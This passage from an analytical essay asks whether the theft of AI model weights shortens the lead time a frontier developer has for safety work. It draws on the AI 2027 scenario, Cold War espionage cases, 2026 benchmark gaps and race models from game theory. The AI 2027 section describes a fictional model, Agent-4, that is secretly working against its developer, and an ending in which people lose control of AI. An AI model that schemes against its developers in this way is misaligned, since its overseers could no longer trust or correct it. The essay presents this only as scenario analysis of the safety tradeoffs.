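AI 2027 is the most detailed attempt to follow such a theft through to a decision about safety. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story of how AI might develop, centered on two invented companies, the American leader OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent. It measures OpenBrain's speed with a research multiplier. At a multiplier of ten, OpenBrain makes as much progress in methods in one month with AI as it would in ten months without it. Overall progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on the supply of chips.

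| Date in the story | Event | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | China begins to merge its AI companies' research | 1.5 in the early part of the year | About six months behind |
| February 2027 | China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 | 3 | Starts work on running the stolen model |
| August 2027 | The US government catches the last Chinese spy | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
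| September 2027 | OpenBrain's safety team asks to stop using Agent-4 | 50 | Two months behind |

In the story, China's intelligence agencies think they can steal only one set of weights before OpenBrain notices and strengthens its defences. They consider taking Agent-1, which would raise China's research speed by nearly half, but wait for Agent-2, which triples OpenBrain's research speed. Dean expected American companies to reach level 3 security for weights in 2026, which would not be enough to stop a state. He has the theft push OpenBrain to level 4, and expects it to need about a year to get from level 3 to level 5, even with government help.

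The two-month lead roughly matches the formula for stolen weights, since Agent-2 is about a month old when China takes it and DeepCent then needs time to get it running. But the theft of the weights cannot explain the whole drop from six months to two. China has also merged its research effort and directed most of its new chips to that effort. And because DeepCent works at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute, it should have fallen further behind by August. It presumably avoided this because a spy passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The story combines all these advantages and has no version without theft, so it does not show how long the lead would have been if China had stolen nothing.

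The small gap becomes important in September, when tests suggest that Agent-4, which now does most of OpenBrain's research, is secretly working against the company. The safety team wants to shelve it, return to Agent-3 and build a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and "DeepCent is just two months behind". They fear that China will take the lead if they stop alone. In October, the people who want to continue make the same argument to a joint committee of company and government representatives.

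The two-month figure slightly understates OpenBrain's lead. DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months earlier, but DeepCent works more slowly. If OpenBrain had worked with a multiplier of 25 for both months, it would have done about four years' worth of ordinary research on methods, which would take DeepCent five months. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June and 25 in August, so in August its lead was between two and five months at DeepCent's pace. That might have been enough for a short pause, but not for a long one.

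The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain continues at nearly full speed and people lose control of AI. In the other, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model that people can monitor, although DeepCent is just as close. It can do this partly because the government combines the leading American projects and gives OpenBrain more compute. In the story, a short lead makes slowing down harder but not impossible. According to the scenario's summary, the company and defence officials who make the decision also stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down, which gives them a reason to continue that has nothing to do with China.

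Kokotajlo and his co-authors conclude that the theft "worsens competitive pressures by reducing the U.S.' lead time". This states the argument about leads clearly, but the story is not evidence for it, because they wrote the leaders' reaction themselves. They did base the scenario partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

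### East German industry

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) measured what espionage did for East Germany, whose productivity was behind West Germany's. They compared the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989 with changes in the productivity gap between the two countries in each sector of the economy. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

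The stolen information narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without it, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If the ratio was 50%, for instance, it would have been about 43% without espionage. This was a modest gain for 20 years of spying, and East Germany remained well behind.

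Two of their other findings bear more directly on AI. Most of the gain came from relatively few pieces of high-quality information, which suggests that losing a few important methods could matter more than many minor leaks. The gains were also especially large in sectors already close to the West German frontier. Chinese AI developers are only months behind, so on this evidence they are well placed to use what they steal. But East German factories made ordinary industrial goods in a planned economy, and a result about their productivity can't be converted into months of lead between AI companies.

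Espionage also seems to have displaced some of East Germany's own research. According to an article quoted by OODA Loop, a security and technology news site, the study found that more espionage was associated with significantly fewer patent applications. Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader. According to the historian Kristie Macrakis, East Germany managed to copy IBM's 360 mainframe computer, but copying was no longer enough in the late 1970s and 1980s, when it tried to make a one-megabyte memory chip.

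A rival that can only keep up still takes away the leader's lead, so this limit does little to help a developer that wants time for safety. But it also suggests that the effect of theft might be reversible. If the leader's security improves, a rival that has let its own research shrink will fall behind again, unlike one that has used the stolen work to build up its own skills.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

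The Soviet bomb project is the closest historical case to a race for one powerful technology. David Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the project, believes that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from it, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, wrote at the time that espionage had let his team skip many very laborious stages. A newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports that some estimates put the time saved at about two years.

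These figures are imprecise because the spies were only one of several causes. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway stresses that the Soviet Union already had a strong community of physicists. Two of them calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material. Holloway thinks the physicists could have continued without the intelligence, though more slowly.

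Stolen information was also of little use until the state was ready to act on it. In October 1941 a Soviet agent sent Moscow a British report which concluded that a bomb could be built within a few years. The Soviets did not act on it, because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Kurchatov did not see the report until about a year later. The project stayed small until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked. Stalin then made the project the country's first priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way.

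Uranium played much the same part in this race as chips do in AI. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where to get enough of it. Their scientists had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reportedly said that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That is perhaps half the time that all the espionage saved, by the higher estimate. The comparison is rough, because the year applies to the reactor and not to the whole bomb, but it supports the view that stolen knowledge helps most when the thief also has the means to use it. The Americans had tried to control the world's uranium, but the Soviet Union eventually found all it needed once it searched in earnest.

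The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. If spying saved the Soviets two years, as estimated, the American monopoly would have lasted about six years without it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the West did not use its monopoly for risky expansion or a preventive war.

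## How long today's leads are, and over whom

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by taking a new Chinese model's test score, finding the first American model that scored as high, and counting the time between the two releases. In 2026 this method gave gaps of about two to eight months, depending on the tests, the models and the date of the measurement.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

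The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to lead this index since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The two averages cover different groups, because some open-weight models are American and a Chinese company can keep its weights private.

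The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office, runs its own tests of AI models and keeps some of them secret. Its statistical method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, which puts models given different tests on one scale. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In computer security, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, which was only four months older.

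Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, publishes an Intelligence Index meant for comparing new releases, with tests that change from version to version. It also publishes a Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index and dates each open-weight model from the day its weights became public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared.

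| Measurement | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
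| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | The same two models | 93 days |

Someone can support the claim that China has caught up, or that it has fallen behind, by choosing when to measure the gap. A gap in time shrinks when a model is released, then grows by a day every day until the next release. Gaps in scores follow the same pattern. According to a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Kimi K3.1 Pro was set to cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to three. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it was 11 to 12 points behind again by early December.

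The release of the weights is also a late date to count from. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's customers could already use the model through its online service on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1. The 52-day figure is better for the argument about leads, because Moonshot could use its own model whether or not it had published the weights.

Raschka's earlier examples show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026, so Moonshot is about three months ahead of the American developers that publish their weights.

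### Why the estimates differ

Two Chinese models appear in both CAISI's results and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker based on the Intelligence Index. The tracker puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind the frontier, while CAISI found a gap of eight months. For GLM-5.2, the gap is 3.4 months in the tracker and six in CAISI's results. The two methods also rank the models in opposite order.

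Much of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on competition mathematics problems and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. The mathematics test has become too easy to separate them, so an index that gives such tests a lot of weight will make the two models look close. In the same month that CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a difference of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. Both findings can be true, because a difference of a few points can represent many months when top scores on a test have almost stopped rising.

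A rival can be close to the leader in most skills but far behind in the one that matters most for a particular danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, less than a point below the best American model in the comparison. On Agent Arena, which estimates quality from the reactions of real users during long tasks, it ranked 13th overall and first among open-weight models (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was about three months behind on Raschka's measure, but it scored only 32.2% on British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, where top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

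Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, or accidentally train it on published questions. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers' own claims also make the gap look smaller than CAISI's results do. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly level with GPT-5.4, while CAISI placed it nearer the older GPT-5. Z.ai put GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

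This is good evidence that public tests overstate the followers' abilities, but it doesn't show that CAISI's figures are exact. Outsiders cannot check a secret test, and CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the contest. To measure the most the models could do, CAISI also switched off some safeguards on the American models for its capability tests, which ordinary users cannot do.

Unreleased models are harder to account for. If a leader waits three months between finishing a model and releasing it, and the rival waits one month, the real lead is two months longer than the gap between their release dates. If the rival waits longer than the leader, the real lead is shorter than that gap. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models.

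Outside evaluators rarely see enough to correct for this, and they may not be able to publish what they do see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." By protecting its lead in this way, Anthropic also makes the lead harder to measure.

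### The gap between American companies

Fewer people measure the gaps between American developers, but the same method works for them. On 23 October 2026 Willison listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the same Intelligence Index score, 53.

Raschka dates Fable 5.1 to 1 September. DoNews dates GPT-6 Astra to September and Gemini 4 Argon to October. So OpenAI reached this score less than a month after Anthropic, and Google reached it 30 to 52 days after Anthropic. Moonshot passed this score on 23 October with a 55, so on this index the leading Chinese company was hardly further behind than Google.

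The result depends on the score chosen. In September, Anthropic had also released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and neither OpenAI nor Google had matched it by 23 October. At that score, Anthropic led by at least three weeks, and its lead was still growing. The ranking also varies by skill. In CAISI's July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 61%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5.

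These figures are rough because they come from a few releases and, like the Chinese figures, don't account for the weeks or months each company may have had its model before releasing it. They suggest that the leading American companies are weeks apart, or at most a couple of months. The two-month domestic gap in the running example is at the high end of that range.

### Months of lead and differences in ability

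A seven-month lead can mean a small or a large difference in what two models can do, depending on how fast AI is improving. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

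METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a rival seven months behind has a time horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.8. If the leader's model can manage 27-hour tasks, the rival's can manage only tasks of about seven hours.

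| How far behind the rival is | Ratio of horizons if they double every 3.6 months | Ratio if they double every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 7 months | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 10 | 3.2 |

When progress speeds up, a follower can be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability. A rival whose models manage tasks half as long as the leader's is 7.2 months behind at the slower pace and 3.6 months behind at the faster one.

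The difference in ability may not have shrunk in 2026, even though Epoch AI's average gap fell from seven months to four. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. At double speed, a four-month gap covers as much progress as an eight-month gap did earlier. This calculation is rough, because METR studied one company and Epoch AI's two averages cover different groups of models.

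Each published gap is the time since the leader was where the rival is now. This understates the lead if the rival works more slowly than the leader did, as with DeepCent in AI 2027. If Anthropic has been improving twice as fast as Moonshot, a measured gap of 93 days means a lead of about six months. If Moonshot is now faster, the lead is less than 93 days.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier results while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of more than two. If the November doubling time is equally reliable, a seven-month lag means a ratio of 3.4 to 4.5 between the two horizons. The ratio is therefore safer to use than the figures of 27 and seven hours.

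Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, the relation between length and difficulty is close to regular, so a fourfold difference in time horizon between models that work on tasks of many hours is a real difference in ability.

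More seriously, the tests may not resemble real work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained programming problems that a computer can mark, and Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If he is right, a seven-month lead still gives the leader an advantage in everyday research, but one much smaller than fourfold.

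### The nearest rival sets the limit

The usable lead depends only on the nearest rival that would not slow down. A theft therefore shortens it only if the thief becomes that rival, or already was that rival and gets closer.

In the running example, the leader is two months ahead of its domestic rival, and a theft cuts its lead over the foreign rival from seven months to three. The table shows how long the leader could halt before a rival caught up, if the foreign rival keeps going at full speed.

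| What the domestic rival does during the halt | Longest halt before the theft | Longest halt after the theft | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 2 months | 2 months | None |
| Slows to half speed | 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Halts too | 7 months | 3 months | 4 months |

The theft takes no safety time from the leader if the domestic rival continues at full speed, but it does take some if that rival slows to half speed. The domestic rival then needs four months to close its two-month gap, and the foreign rival, now only three months behind, catches up first.

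A large enough theft does reduce the leader's time for safety, even when no one else slows down. If the foreign rival gets within one month, it replaces the domestic company as the nearest rival and the leader loses a month. If it copies the leader's newest model during a halt, as in the earlier example, the leader loses both months. The closer the domestic rivals are, the larger the theft has to be to have this effect. With OpenAI less than a month behind Anthropic on the Intelligence Index, a foreign rival would have to come within weeks of Anthropic before it reduced the time Anthropic could spend on safety if it slowed down alone.

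By contrast, if an employee takes a method to the second-place domestic rival and the rival gains a month, the leader's usable lead falls from two months to one. On this reasoning, a company that expects to slow down alone should worry more about leaks to domestic rivals than about foreign spies, at least when it comes to preserving time for safety.

A company's lead over a domestic rival limits how long it can usefully halt for safety, unless the rival would take about as much care. The domestic rival doesn't matter for the balance of power, because the country keeps its lead whichever of its companies is in front. But it does matter for the danger that a company loses control of its AI. If the rival builds the same dangerous system two months later without the extra precautions, the leader's halt has delayed the danger by only two months.

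How far this applies today depends on which measurement is right. If Chinese developers are six to eight months behind the leader, as CAISI found, several American companies are closer, and a theft that saved the Chinese developers three or four months would not change which company is closest. If they are only two months behind, as the Intelligence Index suggests, they are about as close as Google, and even a modest theft could put them ahead of Google, though OpenAI would still be closer to the leader.

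### Why the foreign lead may still matter

Defenders of the argument can reply that domestic rivals are easier to slow down than foreign ones. A government can pass one law for all its developers, inspect their data centres and take them to court. Companies in one country can also bargain with each other under laws they both have to obey. None of this works as well on a foreign company backed by its own government, although some writers propose that states slow down together. A legislature could therefore remove the domestic limit of two months, but the foreign limit would remain.

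Kokotajlo's version of Plan C and Amodei's common legal framework both rely on rules of this kind. Under either plan, the last row of the table applies, and the theft takes away four months.

If this reply is right, the time lost to theft depends on how likely such a law is. If there is an even chance that the domestic rival will halt too, the leader can expect 4.5 months before the theft and 2.5 after it, a loss of two months. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is only 0.4 months. People working for such a law should therefore care much more about the foreign lead as a source of safety time than people who think American companies will never slow down together.

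Theft could also make the law less likely. Anthropic argued in its paper on 2028 that governments may hesitate to regulate when a foreign rival is close behind. If the theft lowers the chance of a joint halt from one half to one fifth, the average after the theft falls from 2.5 months to 2.2. The extra loss is small because the theft has already used up most of the time the law could have protected.

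The order of events matters more. A law can bind domestic companies within months once enough politicians want it, but some security measures take years to prepare, as Clymer pointed out. If a government starts on security only after its companies have agreed to slow down, the seven-month lead may already have shrunk to three months.

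## Whether a closer rival makes developers less careful

The argument about leads depends on the assumption that a leader takes less care when a rival gets closer. Researchers have studied this choice with game theory, modeling developers as players who weigh the prize for being first against the risk of a disaster. In these models, a theft narrows the gap between the leader and the follower. A narrower gap makes the leader less careful in some models but more willing to slow down in others.

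### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the simplest of these models, and most later ones refer back to it. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

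Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the top team is ahead of the next one by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability just under s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, so it has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

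A lead of Δ = 1 equals the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution. Suppose dropping them all would save ten months, and the law holds back the domestic rival in the running example. The theft then cuts Δ from 0.7 to 0.3.

| Enmity | Risk of disaster with a seven-month lead | Risk of disaster with a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | None | 40% |
| 0.25 | None | None |

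If the rivals are at full enmity, the theft raises the risk by 40 percentage points. At an enmity of 0.25 it changes nothing, because a three-month lead is still enough for complete safety. If the domestic company keeps racing two months behind the leader, it is the runner-up with or without the theft, so the leader's safety at full enmity is 0.2 in both cases.

The model shows how a shorter lead could reduce safety, but its assumptions nearly guarantee that result. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, each team chooses only once, and nobody learns anything useful by waiting. The model's figures also depend on the enmity between teams and on how much time a team saves by skipping precautions, and nobody has measured either for real developers.

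### What a spy learns without copying anything

Armstrong and his co-authors also compare what happens when teams know more or less about each other. They assume that chance gives each team a capability between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
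|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race gains little by cutting safety, because a small cut rarely decides the outcome, but it has much more reason to cut if it knows it is just barely ahead. Spying could therefore be harmful even if the spy copies nothing and only reports how far the leader has got. When private knowledge becomes common knowledge, the risk rises in the first two rows and falls in the last. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can fall when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot.

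These results are averages over many races. A leader that discovers it is far ahead can be completely safe without losing the race, so learning where rivals stand can make some leaders more careful and others less. The model also assumes that every team learns everything at once, whereas a spy informs only one side. Developers already learn a good deal about each other from public tests, so a spy would mainly add knowledge of unreleased models.

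The leader may also fail to notice a theft. In the example with full enmity, it would then keep its safety level at 0.7 even though its real lead was only 0.3. The rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and the risk of disaster would be about 60%. If the leader had noticed, it would have cut its safety level to 0.3, and the risk would have been 70%. An undetected theft can therefore be almost as dangerous as a detected one, even though the leader stays just as careful, because the thief wins by taking fewer precautions.

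### Developers that share the danger

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* by letting developers change their speed at any time and respond to each other. They model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that can grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

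Until then, a firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Each firm would like to be ahead, but neither wants to destroy the market. Fudenberg and Koh compare a strategy of always racing with a strategy they call pacing, which works as follows:

1. A firm that is behind always races.
2. The leader may race for a while, up to a chosen distance above the threshold. It then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If it is exactly at the threshold, it moves at the speed of safety.
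3. Firms that are level with each other stay at the threshold together. If they are a little above it, they both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long.

A strategy can last if neither firm would gain by abandoning it alone. Which strategy can last depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards.

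| Effective hazard | What can last | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

Below the lower limit, the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger, even when both firms race. Above the upper limit, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety progress lowers both limits. At g = 0.9 they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger makes firms pace. Patient firms also have more reason to pace, because they care more about the dangers that come later in a race.

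In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a leader at the threshold is slightly ahead. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down until the rival draws level is worth about 0.370 if both then pace, but only 0.340 if both then race. The leader therefore slows down if it trusts its rival to stop at the threshold, and otherwise races.

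### What a smaller gap does in this model

Fudenberg and Koh do not study theft, but their formulas imply that a smaller lead makes slowing down more attractive, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and his co-authors found. A leader that slows down gives up its lead. When that lead is large, the leader loses more profit, and the rival takes longer to catch up and start slowing down too.

With the example's numbers and a constant hazard above the threshold, a leader at the threshold slows down if its lead is less than about 0.29 units, and otherwise races forever. If one unit stands for 20 months of full-speed progress, that cutoff is just under six months. The invented leader would race with its original seven-month lead over the foreign rival, but would slow down once theft had cut the lead to three months.

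The example shows that the effect is possible, not that it is likely. On that time scale, its firms are very impatient, valuing a dollar of profit a year away at less than 20 cents today. The result also requires the rival to start pacing once it draws level. If both firms expect to race, the leader races however large the gap is.

Firms that are exactly level can still both pace, waiting for safety to catch up, if the hazard is high enough and safety is not too far behind. In the earlier calculations of how long a halt could last, the leader's time for safety ran out when the rival caught up. Here the leader might lose its whole lead to theft and still keep waiting for safety, while the rival waits too.

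The model is less useful for judging Aschenbrenner's argument because it assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do. A leader that pauses can therefore only wait for safety to advance, whereas Aschenbrenner wants it to use the time for more alignment research. If safety advances faster when a careful company is ahead, a theft that takes away its lead also slows progress on safety.

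### Hidden models

In another version of the model, a firm can race in secret because rivals see its new capability only after a delay, when it releases the AI system. A firm that starts to race then has the whole delay to build a lead before its rival responds.

Pacing can survive any delay in revealing models if the hazard is high enough, and it never lasts if the hazard is low enough. In between, it can last only if the delay is short enough. With the example's hazard of 0.9 and unit of 20 months, firms can hide their models for up to about 12 months. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is less than two months.

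In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm can respond to a rival that speeds up by speeding up too, and the fear of this response keeps both of them slow. A spy who reveals what a rival has built in secret makes this restraint easier to sustain, because the firm learns of the rival's progress sooner. Firms could get the same benefit without spies by revealing their progress voluntarily. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the same knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous, because teams choose a safety level only once and can use the information only to judge how much safety they can give up.

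### Two countries that can race or pause

Theft may also change how careful the follower is. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. They argue that pausing can be in a country's own interest. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

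A country that races accepts a 15% risk of losing control of the AI if it wins, while a country that pauses avoids that risk but is more likely to lose the race. The leader's chance of winning depends on the capability gap and on how uncertain the technology is. Each country weighs its chance of winning against C, which measures how bad it would be to lose control. At C = 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

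When the gap shrinks, the follower becomes more likely to win, so the leader needs a higher C before it will pause. The follower needs a lower C, because it now has a fair chance of winning without taking the risk. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race where the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology. The percentages are the leader's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

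| C | Leader far ahead (88%) | Leader slightly ahead (73%) | Level (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Leader pauses, follower races | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Leader pauses, follower races | Both race | Both pause or both race |
| 4 | Both pause | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |

A theft moves the countries to the right in this table, which can be good or bad. At C = 1.5, the leader stops pausing and nothing is gained. At C = 2, a moderate theft makes both countries race, while one that closes the gap entirely makes it possible for both to pause. At C = 4, both countries pause when the gap is large, but after a theft, whether both pause depends on trust.

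Roussel and colleagues have each country choose only once, and they leave out the option of continuing with more safety work. Real governments would also disagree about C. But the table shows that considering only the leader can miss half of theft's effect.

### People racing in pairs

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points.

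Unsafe choices also carried a risk, but only for the winner, who could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and those who took more risks in a separate gambling task did not choose Unsafe more often. Players did choose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

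The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The analysis estimates how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with the state of the race.

| State of the race | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe | If the chance was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent chose Unsafe in the last round, after the player chose Safe | 1.8 times as high | 65% |
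| The player is one step further behind, after both chose Safe | 1.3 times as high | 57% |

The effect of the opponent's choice is large and appears in every version of this analysis. The effect of falling behind is much less certain. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. It also appears only when both players have just chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe choice, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play. A simpler analysis that estimates one average effect for all situations also links being ahead to more Unsafe play, but that effect is not significant. The researchers did not assign positions at random, so they cannot show that being behind caused the choices.

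If the estimate is right, theft would make the leader more likely to choose Unsafe and the follower less likely, by similar amounts. Two players who have both just chosen Safe would each have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe if they were level. With a gap of two steps, the leader's chance would be about 36% and the follower's 64%. If a theft cut the gap to one step, the chances would be about 43% and 57%. The average stays at 50%, but the risk shifts towards the player who is more likely to win. The leader's carelessness matters more if only the first powerful AI is dangerous, but if any developer can cause a disaster, the follower's added caution offsets some of the harm.

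The experiment is also weak evidence about AI companies because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while the formal models are about disasters that hurt everyone. It was also a short game for a small prize, with no boards, investors or governments involved. Its clearest finding is that people copy a rival's carelessness, which suggests that a careless thief could make a leader less careful by its example as well as by being close behind.

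### Language models in the same game

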